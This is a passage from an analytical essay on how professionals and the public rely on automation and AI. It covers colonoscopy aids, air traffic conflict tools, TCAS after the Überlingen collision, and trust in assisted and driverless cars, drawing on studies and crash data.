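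Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without such AI software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was not a randomised trial, so the kinds of patients doctors examined without AI may have changed once AI was available. Three months on each side is also too short to exclude seasonal effects or an existing trend. The result does not show whether the doctors lost skill or merely paid less attention, or whether the decline would last.

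Even if the decline is real, patients may still benefit overall. If a clinic's adenoma detection rate rose 14.4 points with the software on and fell 6 with it off, the clinic would find adenomas in more patients as long as the software was on in over 29% of procedures (6 ÷ 20.4). This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different clinics. The more lasting concern is that doctors who have lost skill will have more reason to defer to the AI and will catch fewer of its errors.

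### Legal blame

Malpractice liability depends on whether a doctor departed from customary care, but as Sánchez explains, using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, focuses more on the danger that surgeons will passively accept incorrect advice.

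In September 2026, the ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. He also reported that Britain's medical regulator had received complaints about doctors misusing AI. Sokol advises doctors who accept or reject an AI recommendation to record a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it.

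Fear of blame could improve doctors' decisions if it makes them look for evidence, but it could also distort them. An AI's warning stays on file, so if a doctor wrongly dismisses one, there is a record of it. Ordering another scan or a biopsy is easier to defend than dismissing the warning, even when the warning is probably false and the procedure carries its own risks. Sánchez considers it plausible but untested that AI will lead to more defensive testing. If it does, any rise in how often doctors agree with AI could be partly due to doctors protecting themselves, whether or not they trust the system.

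## Air traffic controllers and pilots

Doctors can usually decide whether to follow an AI, and air traffic controllers can do the same with most of their software. But airline pilots must obey one system almost without exception, even when a controller is telling them to do the opposite. Aviation therefore shows how professionals behave both when they can choose whether to defer to a system and when the rules require it.

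### Keeping aircraft apart

A controller's main duty is to keep aircraft separated. Between airports, two aircraft have lost separation if they are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*). MITRE, a US research organisation, describes the work as mainly manual. Controllers scan a display for each aircraft's position, altitude and speed, and give instructions to pilots whose paths would bring them too close. Two jets flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots, get 16 nautical miles closer every minute, so a controller who spots the conflict when they are 80 nautical miles apart has almost five minutes to resolve it. Controllers can have far less time near an airport.

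Conflict-detection tools project each aircraft's path forward and warn of pairs that will come too close. Conflict-resolution tools also suggest maneuvers, such as turning one aircraft ten degrees to the right. Neither kind needs machine learning, and researchers have mostly tested the tools that use it in simulators. In the European trial with eight experienced controllers, the AI only gave advice. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* describes MAHALO, an EU project that built a machine-learning system to detect and resolve conflicts and used it to study whether such a system should act by itself or support the controller.

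The biggest deployment of AI in 2026 aims to make American airspace more efficient rather than to keep aircraft apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched the $875 million effort in September, and critics said it would not solve the bigger problems with air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, was sceptical about using the new AI tool at Washington's airports, but said that a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). By November the FAA had taken the system nationwide to cut delays and shorten some flights (Broderick, 2026, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*). Controllers who readily accept a shorter route from an AI might still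 not let one resolve a conflict.

### Worse with an aid than without one

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in two simulator experiments. Both simulated "Free Flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots choose their own routes and controllers step in only when aircraft get too close. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second the aid was sometimes inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

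This looks like complacency in fully trained professionals. It does not show that the imperfect aid did more harm than good overall, because an aid can make people worse at finding the conflicts it misses and still help them find more in total. Let u be the share of conflicts that a controller notices alone, r the share that the aid flags, and m the share of the unflagged ones that a controller with the aid still notices. If the controller notices every flagged conflict, the aid helps when

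$$r + m(1 - r) > u$$

If a controller notices 90% of conflicts without an aid, but with one notices every conflict it flags and only 60% of those it misses, the aid helps if it flags more than 75% of conflicts ((0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6)).

Those figures are invented, but researchers have proposed a similar threshold. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that an aid can be worse than none when it is less than about 70% to 75% reliable. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) also concludes that an imperfect aid is worth having in both light and heavy traffic, provided it is reliable enough. However, better average performance does not help passengers on the two aircraft that the aid misses.

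### Alerts that are usually wrong

Making an alert more sensitive can reduce misses, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose a sector has 10 real conflicts a year that the controller has not noticed. A cautious setting warns of 8 of them and gives 40 false alarms, while a sensitive setting warns of all 10 and gives 490. If controllers act promptly on 90% of the real alerts under the cautious setting, they deal with about 7 conflicts. To match that under the sensitive setting, where only one alert in 50 is real, they must act promptly on at least 72% of the real alerts. If they have learned to assume that alerts are false and act on fewer than that, the sensitive setting protects people less.

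Many unnecessary alerts are reasonable given the information the system has. For example, a controller may already have told a pilot to turn, but the software extends the aircraft's current path and predicts a conflict. The controller is right to ignore this alert, but ignoring alerts may become a habit that carries over to the ones that matter.

The investigators of the Washington collision were concerned about desensitisation at that tower, but it does not seem to explain the accident, because the controller spoke to the helicopter almost as soon as the alert sounded. However, he did not treat the conflict as urgent, and the alert gave him little help in judging urgency because it never varied with severity. An alert that shows how likely the danger is might help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of conflict alerts in the cockpit, recommends further research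 on such alerts.

### Where controllers stop accepting automation

In *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the "tipping point", the level of automation at which controllers start to resist. Controllers were willing to accept more automation until it took decisions away from them.

When Bekier repeated the test with people who were not controllers, their tipping point was at the same level as the controllers', so pride in a skill that took years to learn may not explain why controllers object. People in general may want to keep the decision, as Bigman and Gray's experiments on moral decisions also suggest.

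Bekier found that trust and job satisfaction explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept automation. Lee and Moray's model explained far more in the pasteurisation plant, but it predicted what operators did from one trial to the next, whereas Bekier studied what controllers would accept in principle.

Interviews suggest that controllers also resist conflict-resolution tools because they enjoy resolving conflicts themselves. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, spoke to 20 controllers with an average of 15 years' experience. Many said that radar work, including finding and resolving conflicts, was the most motivating part of their job, and their most common complaint was having no traffic. They wanted software to take over the boring tasks. A conflict-resolution tool would instead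 leave them to watch the software work, which is the arrangement Bainbridge criticised.

All 20 also said that automation could not do the core tasks better than humans. Bekier and colleagues admit that the question was leading, so this 15-year-old finding is weak evidence of overconfidence.

Experience with automation does not necessarily make people more willing to accept it. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, people accepted less automation after using it for a task than they had before. In a more recent survey, *User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control*, participants expected automation to increase and safety to decline, and said they did not want to become the backup for a machine. Neither study shows how controllers would respond to a particular piece of advice when busy.

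### Rejecting one's own solutions

Westin and colleagues had sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, resolve conflicts by hand in a simulator, and recorded their solutions. About two weeks later, the controllers worked through the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. There was no algorithm. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but safe solution. The researchers had rotated the traffic patterns and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

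| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| A colleague's solution | 56.6% | 43.4% |

Controllers therefore rejected 64 of 256 pieces of advice (25%) that were based on their own solutions. They thought that all of the advice came from a machine, yet they accepted their own solutions far more often than their colleagues', so whether the advice resembled their own way of working clearly mattered. Prejudice against machines could explain some of the 64 rejections, and so could a dislike of advice from anyone.

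Controllers may also not always solve the same problem in the same way. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, resolve the same conflict four times. Their consistency depends on how specifically a solution is defined. Seven always turned the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, and four always turned it in front, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller with a stable general approach may still dislike a replay that carries it out with the other aircraft.

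To test for prejudice against machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so the test could hardly detect a difference. In questionnaires, they rated the human's solutions as slightly safer, although both sources gave the same solutions. Two controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The researchers would have seen no preference for humans if they had recorded only acceptance, and questionnaires alone might have led them to expect controllers to reject the machine.

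The Shannon experiment does not show whether self-confidence made controllers reject their own solutions, because Westin did not measure it. A very confident controller might reject anything that differs from the plan they have in mind, including their own plan from last month. An unsure controller might have no settled plan and judge each suggestion differently, which would produce the same result. The experiment does undermine the idea that disagreeing with a machine is good evidence that the machine is wrong, because controllers who rejected a replay were rejecting a solution that they, as trained professionals, had chosen for the same conflict.

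The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. A conflict usually has several safe solutions, so a controller who replaces one with another loses only a few seconds, unlike a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis.

Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice when the sector was crowded and 57.0% when it was quiet. Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate the advice when they were short of time. A crowded sector also has more aircraft that could collide, so this is another case in which people may defer more when there is more danger. But the experiment varied the amount of traffic, not the consequences of an error, and the two may have opposite effects. Zhang and colleagues describe a visual search experiment in which people used an aid more when the researchers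 called the task difficult, but relied more on themselves when the difficult task also carried a higher reward.

### A system that pilots must obey

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which works independently of the controller. It follows rules that engineers wrote and does not use machine learning. The system shows pilots nearby aircraft and gives a visual and spoken alert if a collision may be imminent, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). It can then issue a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to climb, descend, level off or hold a certain vertical speed. If both aircraft receive an advisory, their systems coordinate so that, for example, one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

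The pilot has very little time. International guidance expects a response to begin within 5 seconds, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A pilot in level flight who must descend at 1,500 feet per minute needs another 3.1 seconds to reach that speed:

$$\frac{25 \text{ ft/s}}{0.25 \times 32.2 \text{ ft/s}^2} \approx 3.1 \text{ s}$$

Once the aircraft is descending at that rate, each second adds 25 feet of vertical distance, so a pilot who spends ten seconds checking whether the advisory makes sense gives up about 250 feet of separation.

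### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide near Lake Constance in southern Germany. Within seconds of each other, the passenger jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb and a Swiss controller told the crew to descend quickly. The controller repeated the instruction 14 seconds after first giving it, and the crew descended, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The cargo pilots also descended, following a command from their own TCAS. The planes collided over Überlingen, killing all 69 people on the passenger jet and both cargo pilots, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

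German investigators concluded that the planes would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's plan might also have worked, since it would have put the passenger jet 1,000 feet below the cargo plane if the cargo plane had stayed at its altitude. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

The Russian crew followed a human's instruction over a better one from a machine, but this may not have been algorithm aversion, because they had good reason to be unsure which to obey. The investigators found that international regulations on TCAS were ambiguous, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The pilot's guide to TCAS described it as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority. The investigators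 directed much of their criticism at Skyguide, the controller's employer, for its training and safety management.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, gave resolution advisories precedence over a controller's instructions, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Japan had asked for this change after two of its airliners nearly collided in 2001. According to OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and other aviation staff, pilots must now follow an advisory unless doing so would create a greater danger, such as hitting the ground or stalling.

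### How often pilots comply

Pilots often fail to follow resolution advisories (RAs) from the collision avoidance system TCAS. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, using a year of radar data from more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. The same researchers' *What's going on up there?* reports that only 38% counted as followed, while in 58% pilots flew in the opposite direction or did too little. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, IFATCA's reminder to members of the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

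The 38% figure makes pilots look worse than they are. The researchers first scored each response after 8 seconds, but a pilot who reacts exactly as the guidance specifies needs 8.1 seconds to go from level flight to the required descent, and longer if the aircraft is climbing. Some of the "opposite" responses may also have come from aircraft that were still reversing course. To address this, the researchers added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and limits on acceleration.

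After 12 seconds, pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly, so slow scoring cannot explain all of the non-compliance. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with advisories to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted. These failures matter because aircraft ended up further apart vertically when their pilots complied.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and decided that they were safe, which would be under-reliance. Others may have tried to comply but done it badly. Lack of practice is a plausible cause, because the data contain only about one encounter with an advisory per 8,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might go a decade without one. Airline pilots did better than military, cargo and business pilots.

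There is some evidence that training helps. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment in which a training programme was effective. Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs and, on average, for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted, so many of the other runs must have involved only brief lapses. Manufacturers have also tried to make advisories easier to follow. Airbus offers one function that helps crews fly the advisory and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

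### What carries over to AI

The strongest case for making pilots obey TCAS is that two crews have to act at once without talking to each other. A pilot who overrules the system for good reasons can still cause a collision, because the other crew is relying on them to comply. The same argument could apply to AI systems that coordinate several aircraft or cars, but not to a surgeon looking at an overlay, because no other surgeon is relying on them to follow it.

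An AI that warns of a crash seconds away would leave as little time for checking as TCAS does. But a controller with five minutes has time to examine an AI's suggestion, and nothing about TCAS implies that they should accept it unexamined.

Obeying TCAS is also much easier to justify. It does one narrow job with a handful of possible instructions, and engineers can trace each instruction to a written rule. A machine-learning system that resolves conflicts has learned from examples and may fail unpredictably in traffic unlike them. Requiring controllers to obey it would take away their chance to catch those failures, and a long record without a collision, like any track record, would not be enough to show that the failures are rare.

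The TCAS rule lists the dangers that justify disobeying the system, such as terrain and a stall, so pilots do not have to decide in a few seconds whether their own doubts are sufficient reason. A control centre that introduces an AI adviser could similarly list the information that the AI does not receive, such as what a pilot has just said over the radio, and tell controllers to overrule the AI when such information changes the answer.

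## Drivers and passengers

Airlines and air traffic authorities train their staff to work with automation and tell them when to overrule it. Most drivers get little more than an owner's manual. Unlike surgeons and controllers, they also risk their own lives if they misjudge the system. The mistakes they can make depend on how much of the driving the car does.

### What it means to rely on a car

Engineers grade automated cars on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, explains the main levels. Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, help with the driving, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. Level 3 systems drive without constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone must sit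 in the driver's seat and take over when the car signals. Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving under certain conditions with no supervision. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but none exists yet.

| | Human's job | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Watch the road constantly | Looking away, or waiting for a warning | Switching off a system that makes the trip safer |
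| Level 3 | Take over when the car asks | Missing a request, or a failure the car does not report | Driving by hand where the car does better |
| Level 4 | None | Riding in a car that is more dangerous than the alternative | Refusing a car that is safer than the alternative |

A driver who watches a film is over-relying on a Level 2 car but using a Level 3 car as intended. Passengers in a Level 4 car can also watch a film, and the important decision for them is whether to ride in it.

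### Watching videos in the rain

The most detailed recent experiment on risk and reliance in driving concerns Level 3 automation, which is still very rare on the road. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulator with YouTube on a tablet beside them. The drivers had held a licence for 14 years on average but had little or no experience of automated driving. The researchers told them they could do other things while the car drove, but that they remained responsible for safety.

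Each drive covered the same 33 km of motorway in about 15 minutes. The first was sunny and the car drove well. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half their pay depended on how well this drive went, although everyone received full pay in the end.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
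|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

These effects are large. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. That would count against the view that danger does little to stop people from relying too much on machines.

However, every driver did the sunny drive first. The researchers reply that trust usually grows as people use a system, so the order should have raised trust in the second drive and made their result harder to find. This is a reasonable defence of the order, but it doesn't address the swerves. Drivers took over two more times in the second drive than in the first, and taking over at half of the swerves would account for that whole increase. The researchers also asked for trust ratings 10 seconds and 90 seconds after each swerve,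 so half of the ratings came almost immediately after one. A driver who has just felt the car swerve has learned both that the drive is dangerous and that the car is worse than it seemed.

The rain may have had a similar effect, if drivers suspected that the car's sensors worked less well in it. Only the threat to their pay made an error more serious without making one more likely. In the virtual-reality experiment, where height also made errors more serious but no more likely, people checked more but trusted the aid just as much. The two experiments suggest that trust falls when people think a system is more likely to fail, and that people may check more whether errors become more likely or only more serious. Repeating the rainy drive without the swerves and with different amounts of pay at risk would test this.

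Drivers also varied widely around these averages. In the rainy drive, the share of time they spent looking at the video had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so some drivers probably watched it for nearly half the trip. Drivers like these could cause most of the crashes even if the typical driver becomes more careful in bad weather.

### Forgiving a car that leaves its lane

In a third drive, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, and later did it again. Both failures came early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell by about a third in both groups. Among the 20 drivers who had the early failures, trust began to rise within ten seconds after the second failure ended and recovered fully before the drive ended. These drivers also looked at the road more after the car failed, then went back to watching the video about as much as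 before.

Ebinger and colleagues think drivers need help to regain their trust sooner, because they lose the benefits of automation in the meantime. This is questionable, because a car that has twice left its lane for no apparent reason gives a driver grounds for lasting doubt. The car then drove about 23 km without a failure, but by the 3/n rule that surgeons use for complications, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 8 km. The drivers could not rely on the car's good record in the first drive either, because the researchers had told them that each drive used a different version of the system.

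In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a statistical model make errors were much less forgiving than the drivers. One possible reason is that the drivers saw the car work properly again for several minutes, while people choosing a forecaster had to decide soon after seeing its mistakes. Another is that the drivers found watching a video more pleasant than watching the motorway.

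### Danger in stories and on real roads

*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) found a weaker effect of risk. The researchers asked 138 people how much they would trust a self-driving car in eight short stories. The stories varied in whether the car completed its trip, whether fast or heavy traffic made the route dangerous, and whether the person in the car had a physical impairment. The researchers conclude that risk had little or no effect on trust when the car was reliable.

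The paper's statistics only partly support this. For one of the two kinds of driver, the published estimates imply that a dangerous route lowered trust by 1.65 points out of 7 when the car failed and by 0.16 when it worked. But the paper also reports a test in which people trusted the car significantly less on dangerous routes whether or not it worked. These results are hard to reconcile. The safest conclusion is that danger mattered more when the car failed, though this may be because the failures were worse on dangerous routes. In one story, for example, the car misses a road closure at an interstate entrance and runs into the cones.

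Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla with adaptive cruise control and steering support around Delft and Rotterdam. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked how much they trusted the automation and how much they trusted the situation as a whole. Trust in the automation was about the same on quiet, busy and curvy roads. However, the drivers did not feel that any of these roads was riskier than the others, so the experiment could not show whether risk affects trust.

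It did show that drivers overlook a lot of danger. They were meant to press a sensor on their thumb whenever they felt at risk, but they pressed it in only 3% of the moments when they were less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. Half of them admitted that they sometimes forgot, so they probably felt at risk more often than this figure suggests. Even so, drivers can't respond to a danger they don't notice by being more careful. On quiet motorways, the automation reduced the number of times drivers followed this closely from 81 to 11 per hour. A driver who switches it off loses this benefit, probably without realising it.

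The drivers trusted the situation about 8 percentage points more than the automation, and Stapel and colleagues suggest that this was because the drivers were confident in themselves. That would fit the idea that people compare their trust in a machine with their trust in themselves. But a rating of the situation also covers the road and the other traffic, so it isn't a measure of self-confidence.

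The drivers supervised the car closely. They overrode its steering about three times a minute and kept their feet on or above the pedals 66% of the time they used cruise control. They had little choice, because the Corolla's steering support cannot keep the car in its lane without the driver's help. A smoother system gives drivers more chance to stop paying attention.

Ratings for a whole road may also be too coarse, since danger can come and go in seconds. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) instead had 25 people monitor a simulated Level 2 car as other vehicles merged and braked, and modelled how each event changed perceived risk and trust. This is closer to what a driver faces, but a change in perceived risk or trust can reflect both the danger of the event and how well the car handled it.

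### Crashes with driver assistance

Over-reliance is most dangerous at Level 2, where the driver is the only safeguard. IIHS warns that monotonous supervision wears down drivers' attention, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Millions of people now supervise these systems without training. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise alone.

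*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes several investigations into Tesla's driver assistance by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One began with crashes in fog and other poor visibility, in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over. NHTSA escalated it in 2026, and it could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Another covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while driving themselves. The agency has also opened 46 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes in the past decade, more than a dozen of them fatal.

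A driver who keeps looking away in fog because the car has given no warning is making an error of omission. The fog crashes may be consistent with the simulator result, in which drivers on average looked at the road more in heavy rain. Investigators see only the drives that end in crashes, so most drivers could become more careful in poor visibility even if a few do not.

To blame a crash on over-reliance, investigators need to know that the system was driving, that it made the mistake, and that an attentive driver could have corrected it in time. A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why they can't assume even the first of these. A Tesla left a residential street at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, and NHTSA opened an investigation within days, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla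 crash under investigation in US* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as Condon reports. If so, the driver caused the crash by overriding the system, perhaps by accident, rather than by relying on it.

In other cases, the system does seem to have been on. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla's own data show driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a highway median and killed a man. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* three more deadly crashes in which federal records list the system as engaged. Parts of these records are blacked out, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what the car did and whether the driver was watching.

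Tesla says drivers must supervise Full Self-Driving at all times. It added "(Supervised)" to the name after experts and regulators complained that the original was misleading. The company also says that cars using the software have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, disputes this and argues that crashes have recently increased faster than miles driven.

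Even if Tesla's figure is right, it measures the software and the human driver together. Suppose that in a given number of miles the software makes 100 mistakes that would each cause a crash if uncorrected, and drivers correct 95 of them. The 5 resulting crashes don't show whether the software is good or the drivers are. If drivers become complacent and correct only 80, crashes rise to 20 even though the software hasn't changed. Because a supervised car's low crash rate may depend on the driver's corrections, it is a reason to keep supervising.

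### The safety record of robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis do not depend on a supervising driver, so their record is a better measure of how well the machine itself drives. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crash rates with those of human drivers and includes an independent estimate for 2021 to 2024.

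| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Serious enough to report to police, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The first two rows come from Waymo's own analysis. Its cars had about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The human figures cover police-recorded crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raised the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. They could not adjust for time of day. Their methods have passed peer review, and they publish the data so others can repeat the calculations.

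The third row comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS article. Robotaxi companies report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often fail to report real crashes, so the researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles. They also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although they relied on Waymo for the mileage.

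The size of the advantage depends on the place and the comparison. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's data come only from city roads the company has already mapped. The IIHS data included no deaths, but 50 million miles without one is compatible with a rate of six fatal crashes per 100 million miles, several times the American average. The much lower rate of serious injuries in the longer record is better evidence that robotaxis also kill fewer people.

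Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths human drivers cause. If he is right, the public is asking for much more than the 10-point lead that was enough for half of the German students to choose an algorithm for a driving service.

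Older surveys show strong resistance to self-driving cars. In surveys that Rovira and colleagues cite, the share of older adults who preferred a car with no self-driving at all rose from 50% in 2015 to 56% in 2016, and the share of younger adults rose from 35% to 41%. These answers are a poor guide to what people would choose now, because Waymo did not open its service to the public until 2020. Respondents were rejecting a car that they could not yet ride in and that had no record comparable to today's.

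People might still refuse partly because the benefit to each passenger is small. On a ten-mile trip, the chance of being in a crash that injures someone is about 38 in a million with an average human driver and 7 in a million with Waymo. Someone who enjoys driving, or feels uneasy in a car with no driver, may reasonably find a difference of 31 in a million too small to change their mind. Across 271 million miles, however, the same difference adds up to 841 crashes.

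### Drivers who think they are better than average

Another possible reason is self-confidence. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argued in 2021 that many drivers rate themselves above average, so they will only let a car drive itself if it is much safer than the average driver.

This demand is partly reasonable. A driver who only wants to avoid crashes should compare the car's crash rate with their own, not with the average. Most drivers can be safer than average because the average includes people who drive drunk, drowsy or distracted. Suppose nine out of ten drivers each have one crash over a given distance and the tenth has eleven. The average is two crashes, so 90% of drivers have half the average number.

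But a driver who is twice as safe as average is still less safe than a robotaxi. Waymo's figures for crashes with injuries give a c of 0.18, so a driver would have to be more than five times as safe as average to do better. The IIHS figure for all police-reportable crashes gives a c of 0.32, so the driver would have to be about three times as safe. Some careful drivers may be that safe, particularly on the second measure, but a general feeling of being better than most people does not justify refusing the ride.

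Self-confidence also cannot explain why someone would choose a taxi with a human driver over a robotaxi, since their own driving skill doesn't matter in either. If self-confidence decides who defers to AI, people should be much more reluctant to let a robotaxi replace their own driving than a stranger's. If they object equally to both, a dislike of machines or doubt about the safety figures is a better explanation.

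### Whether riding changes minds

Riding in a robotaxi could make people less afraid of it, but passengers learn almost nothing about its safety from their own rides. Someone who takes 100 five-mile trips has about a 0.03% chance of being in a crash with an injury if Waymo drives, and about 0.19% if average humans do. More than 99.8% of passengers would have no such crash in either case. If people who have taken many rides trust robotaxis more, it is probably because the rides felt smooth and ordinary.

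In the Dutch road experiment, an hour's drive had no statistically significant effect on trust in the automation, and neither did earlier experience with adaptive cruise control. Average trust rose from 66% to 72% among people who had never used adaptive cruise control and fell from 62% to 61% among experienced users. These participants had to supervise a car that needed constant help, which is very different from riding in the back of a robotaxi.

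Waymo's growth shows that many people are willing to ride in driverless cars. Its driverless cars covered 20.9 million miles in Phoenix in 2024, up from 74,000 in 2020, although Teoh and colleagues note that the cars were often empty. This growth does not show that riding changes sceptics' minds, because the first people to try a robotaxi presumably already liked the idea. Researchers could test whether it does by offering free rides to a random half of a group who had never taken one, then comparing how often the two halves paid for a robotaxi over the following year.

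Bad news may influence people more than good rides do. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down entire programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Smart Cities Dive reports that Adkins wants people to judge the technology by millions of miles of data rather than by "a single viral video". He is right about a fleet with Waymo's mileage, because one more crash hardly changes its crash rate. But when a company's cars have driven few miles, one death can be a large part of the evidence about their safety.

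People may also transfer their trust from one company's cars to another's, as participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their impressions of an AI from one task to the next. Robotaxi companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable crash rate. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). The allegation may be wrong, but a passenger who gets into a Tesla robotaxi because fifty Waymo rides went well is relying on Waymo's record.

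## Where to use AI assistance

The first two views lead to opposite policies. If people reject good advice, hospitals and control centres should show staff how well the AI performs, make it harder to overrule, or let it decide. If people follow bad advice, they should slow staff down, hide the AI's answer until staff have given their own, or withhold it altogether. Both policies have a good case, because doctors can fail a patient by trusting their own judgement over a correct warning or by accepting a wrong warning from an AI that is usually accurate. Supporters of the third view would add checks only where they prevent more harm than they cause, and supporters of the fourth would start by correcting people's confidence.

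Each policy reduces one kind of error but increases the other. An organisation can avoid some of this trade-off by changing which decisions people make and when they see the AI's answer. It first needs to know whether a person improves on the AI.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

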